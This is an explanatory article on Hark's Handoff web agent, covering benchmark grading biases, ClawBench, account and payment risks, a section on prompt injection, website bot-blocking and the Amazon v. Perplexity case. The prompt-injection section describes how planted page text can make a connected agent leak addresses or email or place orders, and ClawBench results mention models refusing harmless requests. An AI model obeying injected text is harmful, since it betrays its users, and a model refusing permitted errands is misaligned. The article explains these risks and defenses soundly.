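A comparison that runs every model in the same harness can still be biased, because a harness can suit one model better than another. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, mostly office and software work rather than browsing. No harness was best for all ten. The share of tasks completed in full varied across harnesses by 13.5 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and by about 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Hark ran GPT-5.5 and Claude in a harness it had developed for Handoff, those models might do better in one that suited them.

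### How the judge changes a score

Rosset and colleagues found that WebVoyager's automatic judge passed at least 45% of the failed attempts in their tests. WebJudge, the grader for Online-Mind2Web, passed at least 22%, and their own judge passed between 1% and 8%. If an agent's true success rate is $s$, and the judge misses a share $m$ of successes and passes a share $f$ of failures, the reported score will be

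$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

Suppose a judge passes every completed task and 45% of failed ones. An agent that really completes 60% of its tasks would score 78%, and one that completes 70% would score 83.5%. The lenient judge raises both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 5.5.

Human grading produced a similar difference on WebVoyager, where Fara-7B scored 73.5% with the official judge but 62% when Browserbase reran it and had people grade the attempts. Some of the difference may come from the rerun itself, because Browserbase also used refreshed tasks.

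A judge also needs rules for cases where people could reasonably disagree. Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who asks for a table through the booking site Resy would usually accept one through OpenTable, and that rounding $5.95 to $6 is harmless. A judge that required Resy would fail the OpenTable booking.

The revision of WebTailBench shows how much such choices can matter. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 60.4% on the original version. On version 1.5 it scored 69.2% for process and 45.1% for outcome. The tasks and websites changed as well as the grading, so the judge doesn't explain the whole difference, but both new scores differ from the original by more than twice the gap between Handoff and GPT-5.5.

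### Why Handoff scores almost 98 on one test and under 70 on another

Handoff's score is 29 points lower on WebTailBench than on Online-Mind2Web. Other agents show similar drops:

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 97.7% | 68.6% (v2) | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4, in Microsoft's harness | 83.4% | 57.4% (v1.5, outcome) | 26.0 |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion parameters | 72.3% | 40.2% (v1.5, outcome) | 32.1 |
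| Qwen3.6-27B, single agent | 52.2% | 20.8% (v2) | 31.4 |

People graded Handoff's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, while language models graded the other agents' attempts. WebJudge tends to be stricter than people with strong agents, so Handoff's drop from Online-Mind2Web to WebTailBench would probably be smaller if WebJudge had graded its Online-Mind2Web attempts too. WebTailBench seems harder for every agent, and nothing in the table suggests that Handoff is unusually specialized for Online-Mind2Web.

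Part of the reason is that WebTailBench's tasks can be more complex. An agent on Online-Mind2Web often has to find a page and set its filters, while one on WebTailBench may have to compare two shops or prepare a booking with several conditions. Each condition gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, which it then has to notice. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that genuine failures came mostly from poor planning or checking rather than from clicking in the wrong place.

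Using several websites doesn't always make a task harder, though. In the original results, the GPT-5 agent completed 67.3% of the price comparisons but 62.5% of the single-item shopping tasks. Its worst category by far was real estate, at 34.0%. Every agent did poorly there, which Microsoft's researchers attributed to property websites' defenses against bots. Online-Mind2Web, by contrast, mostly avoids websites that block agents.

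Switching browser services can sometimes keep websites from blocking an agent. When Microsoft's researchers generated training data for Fara-7B, switching to browsers hosted by Browserbase raised the share of successful single-item shopping attempts from 9% to 35%. If websites treat Hark's virtual computers and Microsoft's browsers differently, the two companies' agents will score differently even if their models are equally good.

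Stricter grading also accounts for some of the drop. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, whereas WebTailBench's judge checks it against the screenshots and looks for unwanted side effects. GPT-5.4's process score on version 1.5 was 22 points higher than its outcome score, so on at least 22% of the tasks it did most of the work correctly without achieving the user's goal. For example, a website may have blocked it, or it may have got most of the details right but chosen the wrong date.

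Outdated tasks could also have lowered Handoff's score. Microsoft designed the original tasks to stay valid until the end of November 2025, and had to revise 270 of the 609 for version 1.5. If some tasks in version 2 had expired before Hark ran the test, all three models would have lost points on them, and even a perfect agent couldn't have reached 100%.

### ClawBench and the final click

WebTailBench doesn't require an agent to complete a purchase if that would mean inventing information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this final step by letting the agent submit an order and then blocking it before it reaches the shop. Its 153 tasks on 144 live websites include purchases, appointments and job applications. The agent gets the personal details it needs from a fictional user's profile.

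When someone presses "Place order", the browser sends the website a request containing details such as the items and address. A person first went through each task to the end so that the researchers could identify this final request. During the agent's attempt, a browser extension recognizes the same request, records its contents and blocks it. In trials with people completing all 153 tasks, the extension blocked every final request and never interfered with ordinary browsing. The researchers left out tasks that they couldn't safely stop this way and tasks that required a code sent to a phone.

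A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares the blocked request and the record of the attempt with the person's version. The agent may take a different route, but the details it submits have to be right. Sonnet was also one of the eight models tested and got the highest score, 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. Sonnet's grading doesn't seem to have inflated its own score, because human graders passed slightly more of its attempts, 34.6%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed.

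GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%, although OpenAI had reported 92.8% for it on Online-Mind2Web. It averaged only 13 browser commands per task and often quit early. For six of the eight models, many failed attempts stopped at the last confirmation page. Others failed because of bot checks or because the model refused a harmless request.

A second version of *ClawBench* has 130 newer tasks. In the May 11, 2026 standings on NAIL-Group's dataset page, GLM-5.1 was first with 18.5%. It reached the final request in about 63 attempts, but only 24 of those requests matched what the user had asked for. The rest could have left a real user with a wrong order or an incomplete application. In OpenClaw, the harness that Zhang and colleagues used for all eight models in the original study, GLM-5.1 never reached a final request and scored zero. The first version's low scores may therefore partly reflect OpenClaw's weaknesses.

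Neither set of results includes Handoff, as both predate its preview, and Hark didn't publish a ClawBench score when it announced the agent. ClawBench fails an agent that stops before the final step, even if it is waiting for permission. That rule could count against Handoff, which stopped before paying in its DoorDash demonstration. A fair test would have to give Handoff permission in advance or have someone confirm each order without correcting it.

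## Accounts, payments and websites that refuse agents

Handoff can compare flight prices without identifying its user, but ordering dinner through DoorDash requires a customer account, which usually contains saved addresses, a payment card and past orders. If users connect this account to Handoff's virtual computer, they don't have to type in an address for every order, and the agent could find last Friday's curry and order it again.

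Hark Pro invites users to link their email and other services. Wong explained that cards on the home screen then suggest tasks, such as checking in for a flight, approving something for a colleague or uploading receipts to the expenses service Ramp. The software also builds a memory of what the user does, likes and dislikes. These suggestions require continuing access to private messages, whereas a food order requires access to one account for a few minutes.

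In a press release for Hark Pro, Hark described a user buying a movie ticket and the software then looking into parking, offering to reserve a space in a nearby garage and sending the QR code for the entrance. Wong couldn't confirm that this works. If it does, one request about a film could involve accounts with both a cinema and a garage.

### How an agent stays logged in

Large email providers have a permission screen where a user can grant another company limited access, for example to read messages but not send them. The user doesn't give out the password and can cancel the permission later. Many shops have no such screen, so the user has to log in through the agent's own browser. The website then stores a cookie, a small file that keeps that browser logged in, and whoever controls the browser can do nearly everything the user can.

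Some developers keep passwords away from the model. Meta says that Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026, can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Meta puts them in secure storage, where the agent can still use them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. This should prevent the model from repeating a password in a message, but it doesn't limit what the agent does after logging in, such as placing a large, unwanted order on DoorDash.

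In its August press release, Hark didn't explain how it stores logins, how long a virtual computer keeps them after an errand, or whether employees can view the screen. VentureBeat reported that Hark would give more details about security and privacy when the product came out.

With the October release, Hark promised never to sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and to let users delete it at any time, according to Wong. Hark could keep these promises and still train its models on users' errands, which would be valuable because they show where its agent fails on real tasks. It also matters whether deletion covers the screenshots Handoff takes as it works, since these may show addresses and past orders. Hark can only delete its own copies, so DoorDash will still have a record of the order, and a candidate on LinkedIn will still have the message.

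The rules also depend on where the user lives. Vargas advised readers to look closely at account permissions and at regional restrictions on Hark's memory. Someone in a restricted region might have to mention a peanut allergy with every order, but Hark would store less information about them.

### Who approves a payment, and who pays for a mistake

In the DoorDash demonstration, Handoff left the payment for Chowdhury to confirm. One order isn't enough to establish that it always does this, or which other actions need approval. A LinkedIn message to the wrong job candidate costs nothing, but the user can't take it back once the candidate has read it. A sensible rule would require approval for anything hard to reverse, whether or not it involves money.

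Users in the EU have another check. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, payments by agents still fall under PSD2, the EU's main law on payment services, which requires strong customer authentication. Customers generally have to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, although some small or repeated payments are exempt. For an online purchase, the approval applies to a specific amount and payee, so the user would have a chance to notice that dinner costs €150 instead of €15. But the bank doesn't know where the food is going, so its approval screen won't reveal that the agent picked an old address.

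Consumer law also protects users better against theft than against an agent's bad purchase. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a payment the user confirmed normally counts as authorized, even if the agent put the wrong sandwich in the cart. DoorDash could fairly reply that it delivered what the customer's account ordered. The user would then depend on the shop's refund policy or on compensation from Hark, which didn't promise any in its August press release, so the user will probably pay for the mistake.

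Responsibility is less clear if an agent pays without asking. The user gave it access to the card but didn't approve that purchase, so the bank, the shop and the agent's developer could each argue that someone else should bear the loss.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents together, and has no completely reliable way to tell instructions from information. A model will usually ignore a strange command in a restaurant review, as a person would, but not always.

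Connected accounts make a successful attack much more harmful. An attacked agent without any accounts might give its user a wrong answer, but one with access to DoorDash could reveal a home address or place an order, and one with access to email could disclose private messages. Email is particularly sensitive because other websites send password resets there. Handoff's virtual computer keeps an attack on its browser from directly reaching the files on the user's laptop, but it doesn't protect the accounts the user has connected to it.

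Developers of similar agents have reported large improvements. When Anthropic began testing a Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025, attacks in its own tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, it reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards. The tests weren't identical, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic also warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams that target people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

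Even a low attack success rate matters when many people use an agent. If users gave it a million errands and one in 10,000 included a page with an attack, the agent would meet 100 attacks. About 24 would work at a success rate of 23.6%, 11 at 11.2% and one at 1%. The number of attacks is invented, and real attackers would repeat whatever worked, so this example shows only how much the success rate matters.

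Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or run a separate program that scans pages for them. They can also limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Anthropic's extension asked for permission to use each website and for confirmation before purchases, and it blocked some sensitive categories such as financial services. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins. That mode would be enough for much of Chowdhury's dentist search, because most practices describe their services on public pages.

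Handoff's pause before payment also protects users, but only against unwanted purchases. It wouldn't stop an agent from typing the user's address into the wrong form before checkout. Connecting only the accounts an errand needs would reduce that risk, but would make Hark Pro's proactive suggestions less useful.

Hark's August press release includes no figure for how often Handoff resists prompt injection, and Online-Mind2Web doesn't test this.

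### How websites recognize and refuse agents

Every browser sends websites a line of text called the user-agent string, which normally identifies the browser and its version. An agent's developer can use this line to identify the agent or can leave it looking like ordinary Chrome, so websites often check other signs. They may look at the visitor's network address, and many are suspicious of addresses in data centres because few shoppers connect from them. They may also check technical details of the browser, mouse movements and the time between clicks. If the visitor looks like a bot, the website can show a CAPTCHA, ask for a code from the customer's phone or refuse to load the page.

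Handoff is at a disadvantage here because it browses from a data centre. Its user can help with some checks, for example by entering a code from their phone, but not if the website refuses all agents. Handoff's Online-Mind2Web score doesn't show how often websites refuse it.

A developer can also make an agent easy to recognize. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a digital signature to its requests, which lets a website verify that they come from OpenAI. The website can then use the signature to let the agent in without a CAPTCHA or to block it. Hark didn't say in its August press release whether Handoff identifies itself.

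Websites also set rules in their terms of use. LinkedIn's user agreement has long prohibited unauthorized bots that send messages or add contacts. Hark's suggestion to use Handoff for "messaging and recruiting on LinkedIn" seems to conflict with this rule, unless Hark has an agreement with LinkedIn. A recruiter who follows the suggestion risks more than Hark does, because the recruiter could lose an account that took years to build.

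LinkedIn has enforced its terms in court before. In 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that a company called hiQ probably hadn't violated federal hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A company can therefore breach a website's terms even if it doesn't violate hacking law.

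### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The clearest test of these questions for shopping agents is the lawsuit Amazon filed in federal court in California in November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products wouldn't have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

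The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorized computer access, and on a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in violation of Amazon's terms. Amazon also accused Perplexity of refusing to stop when asked. The customers had told the Assistant to shop for them, so the dispute was partly about whether their permission was enough.

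#### The injunction and the appeal

On March 9, 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. It found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what the customers had allowed. There was some precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

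The ban on Comet never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*). Perplexity then argued that the lower court had made numerous errors and that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

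Perplexity's argument about motive is plausible, since an agent that goes straight to a product won't look at many ads. But a company can have a commercial motive and still be right about the law. At the hearing in June, one judge was more concerned that upholding the ban could have "unintended consequences", because Congress passed the CFAA long before AI agents were common, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

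#### The August ruling

On August 4, the day before Hark announced Handoff, the Ninth Circuit threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity. The court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that to win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused a loss. The judges thought Amazon would probably fail to prove the first of these because, in their view, it is the user who accesses Amazon through the Assistant, not Perplexity.

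The main question is whether an agent is more like a tool or more like a person acting for someone else. When Chrome fills in a saved address, nobody would say that Google has entered the customer's Amazon account. The Assistant, however, relies on Perplexity's servers to decide where to click. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court's description of how the Assistant sends those servers screenshots from the user's computer and gets instructions back. The court concluded that the Assistant can't operate wholly independently, because it also needs direction from the user.

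The court also had to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest, and found that both favored Perplexity too, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The court considered only a preliminary injunction under two laws, and it limited its ruling to the facts then before it. The decision does not require Amazon to stop using technical blocks. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who wrote about the ruling for retailers, called it an early and influential guidepost. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar, which is too strong given how limited the ruling was.

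#### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges were wrong about a "uniquely reckless" tool (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Constantin reported that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on how the Assistant works. As of that filing, no court had made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law or Amazon's terms.

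### What the ruling means for Handoff

The decision is encouraging for Hark, but it may not apply to Handoff, because Comet runs on the customer's own computer while Handoff runs on one that Hark provides. A shop could therefore argue that Hark, not the user, is accessing its website. Hark could answer that the user gave the instruction and owns the account, and that people who rent a remote computer are still the ones using it. That answer seems reasonable for a single dinner order that the user confirms, but it is weaker for an assistant that reads someone's email and starts looking for a parking garage unprompted.

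The ruling could also shift responsibility towards users. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, they may also be the one breaking its terms. Amazon made this point to users of Meta's Muse in a pop-up that began appearing on the weekend before the amended complaint. It stated that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use, to which Amazon's customers had agreed.

Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' logins and collects data from their accounts. It also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their history. Meta's statement about secure storage partly addresses the complaint about logins. The personalization complaint is the least convincing defence of customers, because someone who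 sends an agent to buy batteries may be glad to skip the recommendations.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison supports its request that agents identify themselves. But a delivery app lists thousands of restaurants and sells to the public, while an agent like Handoff uses one customer's account to buy food for that customer. In this respect, it is closer to a friend who borrows the customer's phone. Shops still have good reason to care about agents, because unlike a friend, the same software can place orders for a million people at once.

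Handoff's usefulness depends on which websites allow it. If DoorDash blocked agents as Amazon has, one of Hark's main examples would no longer work, however well the model can use the site. Hark could then try to negotiate access, send users to another website or try to avoid detection. Perplexity made Comet harder to block by refusing to identify its agent, but that refusal became part of the case against the company.

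### Websites and payment networks that let agents in

Some companies have decided to work with agents. In September 2025, Etsy let US customers buy from its sellers without leaving ChatGPT, through a checkout system OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The shop's software received the order directly. This kind of arrangement avoids the dispute over access because the seller has agreed to it, and it makes a browser agent unnecessary for that purchase.

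Mastercard's Agent Pay lets shoppers authorize an AI agent to complete a purchase using payment details they already trust, according to *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026). Mastercard offers this in what it calls controlled, consent-based scenarios. Agent Pay could give banks a clearer record of what the customer allowed, which would help in a dispute over an agent that paid without asking, but the shop still has to let the agent reach the checkout.

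## From the August preview to the October release

AI companies often use the label "research preview" for an early version that some customers can already use. When OpenAI released Operator under that label in January 2025, US subscribers to its most expensive plan could use it the same day. Hark's preview on August 5, 2026 consisted of benchmark results, a video of the agent at work and an article about the company's methods. People could not use the agent yet, but they could register for first access. Hark said in its press release that anyone would be able to try Handoff "later this summer". Mehta reported that there was a waitlist and that Hark planned to release the product by the end of the summer.

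### What outsiders could judge before the release

In August, the public could judge Handoff only from material that Hark had chosen. Hark said the agent could easily use the websites of Target, Walmart and OpenTable, but people on the waitlist couldn't yet test this themselves. Mehta found the idea similar to many earlier browser agents, and the bouquet video left out too much of the process to show whether Handoff was better than they were.

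VentureBeat criticized Hark for leaving GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 out of its comparisons. These were the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and both companies had recently made progress in computer use. On Online-Mind2Web, even a perfect score could have beaten Handoff by at most 2.33 percentage points. The omission matters more on WebTailBench, where the older GPT-5.5 had already beaten Handoff and a newer model had plenty of room to extend the lead. Hark needed results against the newest models to support its claim that Handoff was the world's best web-browsing agent.

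Adcock's reputation was another reason to want an outside trial. VentureBeat reported that his promotional style had drawn skepticism before, particularly his grand claims about Figure's partnerships. That history makes a demonstration chosen by his company less persuasive, though it isn't evidence that Handoff works badly.

The human reviewers for Online-Mind2Web had seen Handoff's attempts at the benchmark's tasks by then, but they couldn't give it tasks of their own. It isn't clear whether Hark let anyone in from the waitlist before October or, if it did, what they thought of the agent.

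### The launch of Hark Pro

Hark released Handoff on October 6, two months after the preview and about two weeks after the end of summer, a short delay for a first product. Handoff came as part of Hark Pro, an assistant for the web, iOS and Android that the company describes as an "operating system for your life", according to Wong.

Despite its name, Hark Pro has a free plan. The two paid plans offer more usage:

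| Monthly price | Usage compared with the free plan |
|---|---|
| Free | 1x |
| $20 | 2x |
| $100 | 10x |

The $20 plan includes twice the free allowance and the $100 plan ten times, so both cost $10 per allowance. But the first allowance is free to everyone, so subscribers pay $20 for one extra allowance on the smaller plan and about $11 for each of nine on the larger. Someone who only slightly exceeds the free limit therefore pays the most for each additional errand.

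It's unclear from these multiples how many dinners or flight searches the free plan covers, but Hark's token prices suggest the plan could be generous. If an errand uses about 5 cents' worth of tokens, as in the earlier example, $20 covers the tokens for 400 errands. At GPT-5.5's list prices, without discounts for repeated input, $20 would cover about 17. Hark also has to pay for the virtual computers, so in practice $20 would support fewer than 400 errands.

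### From an agent to part of an assistant

In August, Hark was promoting Handoff itself, and its headline claim was about how well Handoff could browse. In October, people signed up for Hark Pro and got Handoff as one of its functions. The meaning of the name also seems to have changed. Hark had introduced Handoff as a "computer use agent", while Wong used the name for the cloud computer that Hark Pro starts when a user gives it a task.

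Hark had planned this from the start. When it announced its funding in May, it said it would give users early access to a "personal AI platform" over the summer, and its August press release tied Handoff's availability to the first release of that software. The preview focused on one part of the platform, perhaps because Hark could advertise a benchmark score more easily than the platform's memory.

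Hark Pro's home screen has a text box, which the company calls the composer, where a user can type a request such as an order for dinner. The cards with suggested actions are to the left, along with panels, which are small displays of information that the assistant chooses using its memory of the user.

Handoff makes these suggestions more useful, because software that can open an airline's website and fill in the check-in form saves more effort than a reminder does. Some cards don't need a browser. If a colleague is waiting for an answer, for example, the assistant may only have to point to the email.

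Wong called the suggestions themselves "nothing revolutionary". He had seen versions of them from Gemini, Siri, Samsung's Galaxy AI and a defunct app called Poppy. But he thought the stacked cards made Hark Pro feel more like an operating system and looked almost like Apple's work, which didn't surprise him given Chowdhury's background.

This comparison suggests a harder market than the one in Hark's August chart. A browser agent can attract users by completing errands that other agents fail, but a general assistant also has to compete with the Google, Apple and Samsung assistants already on people's phones. Many people will have their email and calendar on those phones before they hear of Hark, which will have to persuade them to connect everything again.

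The proactive functions also need abilities that Online-Mind2Web doesn't test. In Hark's movie-ticket example, the assistant has to work out that the user might want parking and choose when to offer it. Hark promised in its launch material that the software would pace its messages instead of sending them all at once. An agent could reserve a parking space correctly and still annoy a user who doesn't need one. Handoff's 97.67% score is therefore evidence about a smaller share of Hark Pro than of the agent previewed in August.

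### The Mac app and early use

Hark brought the assistant to the Mac at the end of October, just over three weeks after the first release. According to Vargas, it was free, as on the other platforms, with higher limits for subscribers. Mac owners could already use Hark Pro on the web, and the new app still sent errands to a cloud computer, so it mainly gave them another way to reach the same agent.

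The regional restrictions on memory that Vargas mentioned should affect the panels more than Handoff's errands, because the panels depend on what the assistant has learned.

There is little evidence of how well Handoff works for ordinary customers. Wong published his article on launch day, after what he described as a very brief demonstration by Chowdhury over a video call. He had not yet properly connected his own account, and until he did, he was willing to give Hark the benefit of the doubt on its more ambitious promises. His article describes the design and one slow sandwich order, but it doesn't review the assistant in daily use.

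Daily use could reveal problems that don't appear in a short demonstration. A card that suggests paying a bill may be helpful at first but irritating if it reappears after the user has paid. Memory would take even longer to test because the assistant has to learn a preference before it can apply it to a later errand. A reviewer would need several weeks with a connected account to find out whether the suggestions save more time than they take to read and correct.

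### Hardware without a release date

Hark has described its hardware only in general terms. At its launch in March, Hark said it was developing devices designed for its own models. In May, it said the devices would follow the summer release of its models but gave no date. In August, Hark said its first hardware product was in development. When Hark Pro came out in October, the company still wasn't ready to share anything about that product.

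Handoff runs in a data centre, and people can already use it from an ordinary phone or computer, so Hark can find users before it has any hardware to sell. But the device will therefore have to do something useful that the phone app can't.
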